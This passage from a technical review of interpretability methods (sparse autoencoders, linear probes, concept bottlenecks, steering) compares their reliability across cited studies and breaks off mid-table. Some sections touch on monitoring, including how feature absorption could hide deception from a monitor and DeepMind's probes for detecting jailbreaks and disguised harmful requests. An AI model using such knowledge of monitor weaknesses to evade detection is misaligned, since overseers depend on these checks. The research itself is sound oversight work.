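Templeton and colleagues report that their SAEs explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, so up to 35 per cent of it lay outside the features. This fraction doesn't show how much the missing part matters to the model. To find out, researchers substitute the rebuilt activations for the originals, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse its predictions become. Bricken and colleagues express the result relative to removing the layer's output altogether:

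loss recovered = (loss without the layer − loss with the SAE) ÷ (loss without the layer − original loss)

If removing the layer raised the loss from 3.0 to 4.0 and the SAE's reconstruction raised it to 3.21, the loss recovered would be 79 per cent. Their dictionary of 4,096 features did recover 79 per cent, and the one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5 per cent. Such percentages can make an SAE look better than it is, because removing a whole layer may raise the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction gets a high percentage.

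McDougall and colleagues report the increase in loss directly, and it was consistently higher for SAEs on the residual stream than for those on MLP or attention outputs, although the unexplained fraction was about the same. This makes sense because a reconstruction of the residual stream replaces everything the later layers receive, while an MLP's output is only one contribution to the stream. For a few SAEs, they added a short final phase of training that also penalises changes in the model's predictions, much as FACE does for matrix factorisation.

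Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of rare features, so each further gain in the loss recovered would take more dictionary entries than the last. This seriously limits searches for dangerous concepts, because if no feature for a concept turns up, the model may not represent it, or the concept may lie in the part of the activations that the SAE failed to rebuild.

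## Are the features a property of the model or of the autoencoder?

Even an SAE that rebuilt every activation perfectly could have the wrong features. The toy dictionaries with and without "striped on grass" rebuild all four images equally well, but the wrong one has a lower sparsity penalty. In other cases, several dictionaries may have the same loss even with the penalty.

Suppose the toy layer has two more units, in which spots and sand behave exactly as stripes and grass do in the first two, and no image contains concepts from both pairs. An SAE with five entries can give each of the four concepts its own entry and use the fifth for a merged pair. Merging stripes with grass lowers the loss exactly as much as merging spots with sand, so the random initial weights determine which pair the SAE merges. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data cannot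 determine its parameters.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs that reconstruct activations well also recover the correct features, using artificial activations whose true features they knew. The features were 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and each input was a sum of about 20 of them. The researchers trained four kinds of SAE with the right dictionary size and sparsity: TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK, which keeps the largest strengths in a whole batch of inputs. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained 71 per cent of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent of the true features, while the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

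When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them and BatchTopK recovered only 3. The data therefore contained enough information to find the features, but BatchTopK learned a different dictionary.

### Two SAEs with different random starts

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much the random start matters in a real model. They trained two SAEs that differed only in their initial weights. Both had about 32,000 entries, rebuilt the output of one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

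The entries of an SAE have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. They matched the entries once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. The two five-entry dictionaries in the toy example would share 80 per cent of their features by this rule.

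The two real SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

Features found in only one SAE were harder to interpret on average, but some were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its closest match in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single SAE will therefore probably miss some interpretable features.

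The overlap shrank as dictionaries grew or more features could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with a penalty on total strength overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even though TopK did best in the artificial test. Agreement between runs doesn't show that a dictionary is correct, since every three-entry run on the original toy layer could learn "striped on grass". Agreement can also come from sharing a random seed. Google DeepMind used the same seed for every SAE in the first Gemma Scope suite, and Paulo and Belrose think this probably explains an earlier report that features matched well between neighbouring layers.

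More training data makes the features more consistent, but reconstruction levels off long before the features do. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors with a reference trained on 500 million. With 5 million, reconstruction was already close to the reference. But for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of the features had a close match in the reference, rising to 29 per cent with 50 million. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that such dictionaries converge on the same features under certain conditions, two of which are demanding. Training must approach the best possible dictionary, and there must be only one best dictionary, which is not the case in the five-entry example.

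The disagreement may be less serious than it looks from the percentages. Ghosh and colleagues cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable features contributed little to reconstruction and clustered in small subspaces that recurred from run to run. Different runs would then recover, say, the same plane in which activations vary, but with different axes. This should reassure a researcher who uses many features together more than one who wants to know what a single feature means, because two choices of axes in the toy plane gave grass opposite effects on the zebra score.

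### Does a larger dictionary settle the matter?

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. Atomic features do not divide into simpler ones.

To test for completeness, they inserted features from an SAE with 1,536 entries, one at a time, into an SAE with 768 entries for one layer of GPT-2 small. If an inserted feature lowers the reconstruction error, it adds something that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it raises the error, the smaller dictionary already covered the same information, which is now counted twice. The 657 features without a close counterpart in the smaller dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure", tended to lower the error, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

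To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the dictionary of another SAE. This "meta-SAE" takes each of 49,152 decoder directions as input and rebuilds it from about four of its own 2,304 entries. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, "German" and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time. In the toy layer, a meta-SAE could correctly split "striped on grass" into equal amounts of stripes and grass.

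However, the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. The rest may include a component specific to Einstein, so the feature may be more than a combination of the others. The experiment still shows that many features in a large dictionary share recognisable parts. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives the right dictionary and advise researchers to try several sizes for each task.

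### Splitting and absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features for the first letter of a word, because the correct answer is never in doubt. They used the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, with linear probes for comparison. In one SAE, the feature for "starts with L" had split in two, one for capital L and one for lowercase. This splitting is fairly harmless, because an analyst can find both features and use them together.

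Absorption is harder to notice. Another SAE had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which had a separate feature. The decoder direction of the "short" feature had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But the "short" feature was about five times as strong on "short" as the main feature was on other words, so it added roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the activations.

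To check that the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues gave it prompts that asked for a word's first letter. Zeroing the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" add directions of length one at right angles to each other:

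| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "short" entry | "short" only | "short" plus "starts with S" |
| Active on the word "short" | Both entries | The "short" entry only |
| Total strength on that word | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2 = 1.41 |

Both versions rebuild the activations perfectly, but absorption has the lower penalty. Merging stripes with grass took up an extra entry, because each also occurs alone. The word "short" never occurs without its S, so absorption needs no extra entry and can happen even in a dictionary with none to spare. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features and an SAE with four entries. The SAE recovered all four features when they were independent, but when the second appeared only with the first, the entry for the first became inactive whenever the second was present.

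They measure absorption as follows:

absorption rate = words on which another feature has absorbed the letter ÷ words that the probe classifies correctly

A word counts as absorbed only if every feature for the letter is inactive and one other feature has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. This probably underestimates absorption, since several features can share an absorbed concept. Even so, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. More training data doesn't reliably reduce it, according to Ghosh and colleagues.

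Absorption is a particular problem for monitoring because a feature for deception might not activate on the kinds of deception that are common enough to have their own features.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

If a score is meant to show that an SAE has found what a model learned, it should be low for a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to predict where the features were active. For the larger models, these predictions were often about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained models. Reconstruction scores were often similar too.

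As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the descriptions then did little better than chance. One likely reason random networks score highly is that most words are rare, and a random network still turns the same word into similar activations, which an SAE can pick out and a language model can easily describe.

The features differed between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. In random models it stayed low, and many features responded to only one or a few tokens.

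Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, the decoder directions stayed fixed at random values while the encoder learned. In another, the encoder weights stayed fixed. In a third, each decoder direction could move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point had to stay at least 0.8. The table combines their results for Gemma-2-2B with those of Heap and colleagues.

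| Score | Trained against random networks | Trained against random dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of descriptions | Often similar in larger models | 0.90 against 0.88 for directions near their random start |
| Explained variance | Often similar | 0.85 against 0.79 near the start, 0.58 with fixed directions and 0.60 with a fixed encoder |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | No comparison | 0.70 against 0.70 with fixed directions and 0.65 with a fixed encoder |
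| Changing one fact without changing others | No comparison | 0.72–0.74 against 0.57–0.62 with fixed directions and 0.63 with a fixed encoder; no drop near the start |
| Spread over different tokens | Clearly different in later layers | No comparison |

The first and third scores perform worst. In a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, some feature will match almost any concept by chance, so finding a good detector is weak evidence that the SAE has found a feature of the model. Explained variance and the editing test do distinguish a trained dictionary from a fully random one.

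Korznikov and colleagues emphasise the near-equal results of the version whose directions stayed close to their random start, but those directions are far from random. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random vectors in the 2,304 dimensions of this layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training could therefore turn the directions substantially towards real features. The results for fixed directions and for a fixed encoder are a fairer test, and they are mixed.

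Both studies show that some of the usual evidence that SAEs find learned features is not good evidence. Neither shows that SAEs fail to find them, and both groups of researchers say so. A new SAE should at least do clearly better than both the same SAE on a random network and a random dictionary on the original network.

### Constraints and shared dictionaries

Restricting the directions an SAE may learn can make its features steadier. Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, require each direction to be a weighted average of real activations. In the toy layer, this rules out (0, 1) as the direction for grass, because no average of the four images points that way. The restriction still allows the direction of image C, so it wouldn't prevent a "striped on grass" entry.

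Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested dictionaries target absorption instead, may do little for rare features. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test, Matryoshka SAEs recovered somewhat more medium-frequency features than the others but missed some of the most common ones.

A feature shared by several models is less likely to be an accident of one SAE. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE on three image models (ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2), with a dictionary common to all three and a private one for each. Earlier methods only gave matching features the same number and kept a separate direction for each model. The common dictionary alone explained 54 per cent of the variance, and adding the private ones raised this to 60 per cent.

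These figures partly reflect the training loss, which rewards the common dictionary for reconstruction and penalises differences between the models' feature strengths. CLIP is a better test because Zhu and Luo left it out of training, and the common dictionary still explained about half the variance in it. However, the SAE with fixed random directions explained 58 per cent of the variance in a language model. The two figures are not directly comparable, but they are a reason to run the CLIP test with a random dictionary too.

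### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that SAEs can be unstable even if there is a single correct dictionary. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a list of M, that the directions do not overlap too much, and that the features occur in every combination of K, with freely varying strengths. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary can rebuild the activations exactly with fewer than K active features, and any dictionary with fewer than M entries needs at least 2K active features. Any dictionary that rebuilds the activations exactly with the same M and K must be the correct one.

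The condition on strengths explains how the autoencoder could favour a "striped on grass" entry in the toy layer. Stripes and grass always had a strength of 1, so every image with both sat at the same point, and one direction could rebuild them all. If the two strengths varied independently, those images would fill an area, and no single direction could rebuild them all. The theorem measures sparsity by the number of active features, but a penalty on total strength could still favour a merged entry, with a separate stripes or grass entry supplying the remaining strength.

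Real SAEs are too small to hold every feature, so Peng and colleagues also prove that a small dictionary with suitable sparsity should recover the most common atomic features first. They tested three consequences on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries:

- Features of small dictionaries should reappear in all larger ones. About 70 per cent of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 entries had a match in each of the five larger sizes.
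- SAEs trained on different texts should share features. They shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis.
- General features lost through splitting should return in larger dictionaries. The feature for words starting with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then improved again. This dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features as the largest, so overly strict sparsity may have caused the splitting.

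These results conflict less with those of Paulo and Belrose than they first appear to. Their overlaps of 42 and 30 per cent fall within the range of 26 to 59 per cent, and Peng and colleagues use a looser test that compares only decoder directions. The 70 per cent that persist are about 3,000 features, or 2 per cent of the largest dictionary. So we have good evidence for a stable core of common features, at least in embedding models, but much less for the many rare ones. Paulo and Belrose found a less consistent link between how common a feature is and whether it recurs. The most common features recurred in all nine SAEs and the rarest appeared in only one, but many unshared features were active more often than shared ones.

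### How stable are CAVs and concept units?

The other two placements have less room to vary, because people decide in advance what each vector or unit should represent. A linear support vector machine has a single best boundary, so the same examples always give the same concept activation vector (CAV), whatever the random start. A CAV does vary with its examples, but Wenkmann and Garreau showed that this variation shrinks as the number of random images grows. In a concept bottleneck, the labels determine which concept each unit represents. The most heavily weighted concepts for each bird species were also largely the same in Espinosa Zarlenga's two independent bottlenecks, which had different random starts.

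These results and the overlap between SAEs measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They are also weak evidence of whether a vector or unit is right, since the widest-margin CAV for grass gives the same wrong TCAV score on every run.

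## Which placement detects a known concept best?

Detecting a concept means deciding whether it is present in a new input, and researchers can measure success the same way for all three placements. When labelled examples exist, the best detector in most tests is a classifier trained on them, either as a linear probe or as part of the network's own training. SAEs, which learn without labels, usually do worse.

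### Concept bottlenecks against linear probes

Koh and colleagues compared the concept predictions of their bottleneck models with those of linear probes on an ordinary network trained only on the final task.

| Model | Knees: typical error in a concept (RMSE) | Birds: wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.543 | 3.1% |
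| Linear probe on an ordinary network | 0.680 | 9.3% |

The comparison favours the bottleneck models because their concept labels were also used to train the layers before the concept units. A probe's labels are used only to weight the units of a finished layer, and the ordinary network was not trained to distinguish bone spurs from calcification. The same study also trained a network to learn the concepts alongside the answer without a bottleneck, which would be a closer match. Its concept errors would show whether the advantage comes from the labels or the bottleneck.

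On the birds, the probe's errors aren't even evidence that the ordinary network lacked the information. All birds of a species have the same attribute labels, so looking up the attributes of the network's predicted species would give no errors on the 82.5 per cent of photographs it classified correctly. If each wrongly predicted species shared 80 per cent of its attributes with the right one, the overall error would be 17.5 × 0.2 = 3.5 per cent, about the same as for the bottlenecks.

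Koh and colleagues conclude that people who know which concepts matter should train the model on them. This is sensible for a new model but doesn't help with a finished one. Whitened axes also scored higher on purity than TCAV's vectors, but that comparison too was biased against the vectors.

### SAE features against linear probes on 113 tasks

SAEs and probes are easier to compare fairly because both can work on the same trained model. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page, a name belongs to a basketball player, or one sentence follows logically from another. They ran each text through the language model Gemma-2-9B and recorded the last token's activations at layer 20. They repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

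For an SAE probe, they passed the activations through a published SAE and picked the k features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples. They then fitted a logistic classifier to those features alone, usually with k set to 16 or 128. If a few features match the concept, a classifier restricted to them should be less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. This should help most when examples are few or wrongly labelled.

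In the toy layer with the three-entry dictionary, the "striped on grass" feature has an average strength of 0.89 in images with stripes, while the "stripes" feature averages only 0.5. Both average 0 in the other images. With k = 1, the method therefore picks "striped on grass", which finds the stripes in image C but misses them in image A. Adding the "stripes" feature fixes the mistake. Real SAE probes also became more accurate with a larger k, and with SAEs that allowed more features to be active at once.

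The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, XGBoost and small neural networks. For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method that did best on validation data, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines plus SAE probes. They measured whether adding the SAE probes raised the AUROC on separate test data. Choosing on validation data kept them from trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happened to score best on the test data.

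| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks; average AUROC slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Imbalanced data | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels flipped | No meaningful gain over logistic regression |
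| Shifted data | Test texts altered, for example by translation (8 tasks) | Often worse than logistic regression |

Adding another method to choose from can lower the average test score, because the method that scores best on the validation data isn't always the best on the test data. Validation data would have been a poor guide when labels were wrong or the data had shifted, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those cases.

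One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 on French translations of the same texts, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. On this task and one other, dropping features that a language model judged irrelevant raised the AUROC by 0.02 and 0.05, much less than the shift had lowered it. The probe therefore seems to fail mainly because the relevant features don't generalize, rather than because it relied on irrelevant ones.

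An earlier test at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes when it used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, not just at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 tasks, SAE probes won 19.6 per cent of the time, up from 2.2 per cent. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent when they gave the baselines a comparable advantage by adding a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. They write in a forum post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, that throughout the project, promising results for SAEs disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

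The results on the 113 tasks are good evidence that published SAEs give little practical help with detection. They are weaker evidence about whether the SAEs' features are real, because even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, as Kantamneni and colleagues recognise.

### Disguised requests at Google DeepMind

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 from a task closer to real safety work. The task was to detect whether a user's prompt to a Gemma 2 chat model had harmful intent, even if the wording concealed it. Some harmful prompts contained a jailbreak, which is text designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

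The probes' training set had 4,046 prompts. Their test set had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises the probes had never seen. A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the test prompts. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features fitted it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but were clearly worse on the test prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

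To test whether the SAE had lost relevant information, the researchers trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations. It scored lower than a probe trained on the original activations, by 0.002 on familiar data and 0.048 on shifted data. So the SAE had failed to reconstruct some of the information that made the ordinary probe robust, and a test on familiar data alone would hardly have revealed the loss.

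The baseline scored 0.999, so an SAE could at best have tied. The SAE's clear loss is still informative, but it has several possible explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, or the SAE may have failed to learn the concepts that make it up. Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in the discussion of the results that even a perfect SAE might not help. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is a separate claim. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if probes can detect it and SAEs can't.

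### Replications and a partial reversal

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested linear probes and SAEs on artificial activations built from features that the researchers chose. The probes detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. Because the features were known, this gap can't be due to human labels that don't match the model's concepts. But the researchers sampled 2 million activations with known labels for this test, far more than anyone would have for a real concept.

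The gap also appears in images. On Imagenette, a small set of photographs, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.998 for a linear classifier. The best combinations of SAE features scored 0.897 and 0.752, depending on the type of SAE. The methods did not have equal supervision, as the paper notes, and the classifier was scored on its own training data.

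Newer SAEs have not done much better. The design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat older ones on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, but only marginally on the 113 tasks. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) introduces a method that makes features more consistent between training runs, and it did about as well as the strongest SAEs on the same tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites SAEs' losses to simple baselines as a sign that the usual scores overstate how useful SAEs are.

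Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) present the main challenge to linear probes in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They point out that in superposition a concept can lie along a direction and still be impossible to detect with a weighted sum. If the toy layer also represents water, images without grass can be at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) or, when they contain both stripes and water, (1, 1). An image with only grass, at (0.6, 0.8), lies inside the square formed by these four points, so no straight line can separate it from them.

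For a million concepts of which 100 are active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that linear detection requires about 20,000 units, while non-linear methods need only about 920. A typical transformer layer has around 4,000. Their alternative is sparse coding, which searches from scratch for a few dictionary entries that rebuild each activation vector, without using an encoder. This can also fail. In the toy layer, it would represent stripes with water as 1.25 of grass and 0.25 of stripes, because those strengths add up to 1.5, less than the correct answer's 2.

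On artificial data, sparse coding with the true dictionary recovered the concepts almost perfectly, even in new combinations. It didn't close the gap when it used an SAE's dictionary, so the researchers attribute the problem to the directions that SAEs learn rather than to the encoder. In real models, sparse coding with a learned dictionary beat TopK SAEs on all eight tasks for Gemma-2-2B. It was also the only method without labels to beat probes on the raw activations of Pythia-70M. A win on such a small model is a reason to improve dictionaries but hardly a reason to stop probing, since the DeepMind result shows that a linear probe can detect even a complicated concept almost perfectly in a larger model.

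### How many labels does each placement need?

The bottlenecks used far more labels than a typical probe. Koh and colleagues had over 360,000 medical grades for the concepts in the knee x-rays. They found that a quarter of the x-rays was enough for predicting the severity of the arthritis, but this finding did not cover detecting the concepts. Label-free bottlenecks avoid the labelling by relying on CLIP's output instead.

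A probe may need only a handful of positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers using 1 to 10 positive examples. Using many negative examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty), rather than as many negatives as positives, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average, but made almost no difference with 50 to 150 positive examples. Doubling the positive examples with ones written by a language model helped about as much as doubling them with real ones, but performance fell when most of the examples were model-written. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, as they acknowledge, so a subtler one may need more examples.

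Training an SAE requires no labels, but someone still has to find the feature that matches the concept. If they use labelled examples to find it, the SAE saves little labelling, since it gave no average gain on the 113 tasks even with two training examples. Searching the features' descriptions requires no labels, but it can fail. One feature detected Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but a search for "Italy" would have missed it because its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

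### Known and unknown concepts

All of these tests start with a concept that someone has already named. *Position* argues that this explains the poor results for SAEs, including those from AxBench, another large benchmark. The paper considers SAEs especially powerful for discovery, where the task is to find concepts rather than detect one given in advance. A familiar concept can still be "unknown" in this sense. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that surprising headlines get more clicks.

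The paper's main examples come from two studies. Movva and colleagues studied what makes people engage with news headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Their method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, short word sequences or prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful.

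Lindsey and colleagues studied how a language model completes a rhyme, using close relatives of SAEs. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model planned the rhyme, and interventions confirmed it. A researcher with only linear probes would have had to guess that "rabbit" was worth testing.

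Unreliable features can also be useful for discovery. Once people have used a feature to find a concept, they can label the data for that concept directly and no longer need the feature. A "protest" feature that misses half the headlines about protests is a bad detector, but it can still lead people to a correct hypothesis.

This check catches false suggestions but not missing ones, and most SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test missed over 90 per cent of the true features.

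Both SAE features and ordinary classifiers can help discover unknown concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to look for faults in their datasets. In a collection of human and AI writing, they noticed that AI texts tended to end in a full stop, so a classifier could succeed by looking at punctuation. They then ran an ordinary logistic classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation, a result that would have revealed the same fault.

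This shows that researchers can make such discoveries with a probe, but not that they would have made this one that way, since they already knew what they were looking for. Smith and colleagues similarly learned from an SAE feature for question marks that only their harmless prompts contained questions, and they are not sure they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. They removed such differences before the final tests, so the SAE probably improved the linear probe that outperformed it.

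Having suitable labels may matter more than knowing the concept. Marks describes a classifier that predicts people's occupations from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender. The concept is known, but if gender and occupation always go together in the available data, a probe cannot learn to tell them apart. With an SAE, a person can pick out the gender features by reading their descriptions. In this test, however, simply deleting gendered words also worked well.

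A better test of the claim about discovery would hide several concepts in a dataset or a model and give teams using different methods the same time and computing power to find them. If teams using clustering, text search or a language model found as many concepts as teams using SAEs, then SAEs would not have the claimed advantage. Marks reports that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline in one such exercise. The headline study did compare SAEs with alternatives, but Movva is also a lead author of *Position*, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence. The replication should include a random dictionary as a control.

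The other half of the distinction could also fail if SAEs or sparse coding regularly beat strong probes on labelled concepts in large models. Their present weakness would then look like a fault in how researchers train dictionaries rather than a consequence of knowing the concept in advance.

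## Does the model use the concept, and can one act on it?

A concept that a probe detects perfectly may still play no part in the model's answer, as with stripes in the toy "meadow" score. Ordinary training doesn't force a network to discard information that a particular answer doesn't need. A probe may also succeed because the concept usually appears alongside another that the model does use.

### Did the probe read the concept or learn it?

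Some of a probe's accuracy may come from the probe itself, which can memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. Suppose a probe predicts whether each word in a text is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out, it could do well just by learning that "walk" is usually a verb. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and relabels the texts so that each word always has its own tag. A second probe of the same design then learns these labels:

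selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks at tagging parts of speech, but more selective. Barez and colleagues read low selectivity as a sign that one can't tell what the probe exploited. It does not show that the layer lacks the property.

An experiment in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) shows that selectivity can be hard to interpret. The paper's method, which reads a property by prompting the language model, tagged about 94 per cent of words correctly but also learned 74 per cent of the random tags. It had the worst selectivity of the methods tested, although it had ranked best in the paper's other experiments. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels can only be due to the probe. If activations clearly identify each word, any fixed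 tag is easy to look up. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that control tasks don't resemble real language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same random tag.

Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect a probe of using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

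But a control task tests only the probe. A highly selective probe for stripes would still leave open whether the model uses them.

### Removing a concept from the activations

To find out, one can remove the concept and run the rest of the model. The simplest way is to delete everything along the concept's direction v, a vector of length one:

new activations = activations − (activations · v) × v

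In the toy layer, removing (1, 0) sets the first unit to zero. The meadow score stays the same for all four images, so it doesn't depend on stripes. The zebra score for image C drops from 3 to −0.2, although the image should still score 1 without its stripes. Image B, which has no stripes, drops from 1 to −0.2. The formula also deletes the 0.6 that grass adds to the first unit, so part of the damage is unrelated to stripes.

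A more precise removal uses one vector, w, to measure the concept and another, d, to subtract it:

new activations = activations − (w · activations) × d

With w = (1, −0.75) and d = (1, 0), image B does not change and image C scores 1. Nobody knows these vectors exactly for a real model, so it makes sense to repeat the test with a random direction and to check how the removal affects inputs that lack the concept.

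Chanin and colleagues' experiment on first letters is a well-controlled removal. They zeroed the "short" feature both with and without its "starts with S" component, so they could tell that the model used that component and not just the rest of the feature. A removal with no effect would be harder to interpret, because another direction might carry the same information.

### What each placement guarantees

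A linear probe doesn't guarantee that the model uses the concept. A strict bottleneck guarantees that the model computes its answer from the concept units, but because of leakage, a unit's effect may not come from the concept it is named after. An SAE guarantees neither that the model uses a feature nor that the feature's effect comes from the concept it is named after, so one has to change the feature and see what happens.

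Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for all 65,536 features of an SAE trained on a CLIP image encoder. They scored how well each feature's activity matched its best label from a fixed list of concepts. They then set each feature to a high value while a vision-language model described a blank white image in one word, and measured how close that word was to the label. "Clear" and "strong" in the table mean above average.

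| | Strong effect on the answer | Weak effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clear label | 18.8% | 19.9% |
| Unclear label | 25.0% | 36.3% |

Kulkarni and colleagues stress that only 19 per cent of features have both a clear label and a strong effect. That figure depends on using the average as the cut-off for each score, and 17 per cent would have passed both cut-offs even if the scores were unrelated. More tellingly, 49 per cent of the clearly labelled features had a strong effect, against 41 per cent of the others. So a clear label is only slight evidence that changing the feature will produce the concept, at least in this very artificial test.

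There may also be no feature for the concept. The same SAE had a matching feature for 96 per cent of 1,197 simple visual concepts, but for only 55 per cent of 7,827 concepts related to ImageNet, the dataset it was trained on.

### Three directions for steering

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs:

steered activations = activations + α × v

The researcher chooses the strength α. The methods differ in where v comes from. The table shows the result of using each method to try to add grass to image A, which has only stripes and a zebra score of 2. Adding grass should raise the score to 3.

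| Method | v | v for grass | Image A with α = 1 | Zebra score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The classifier's weights | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.75 |
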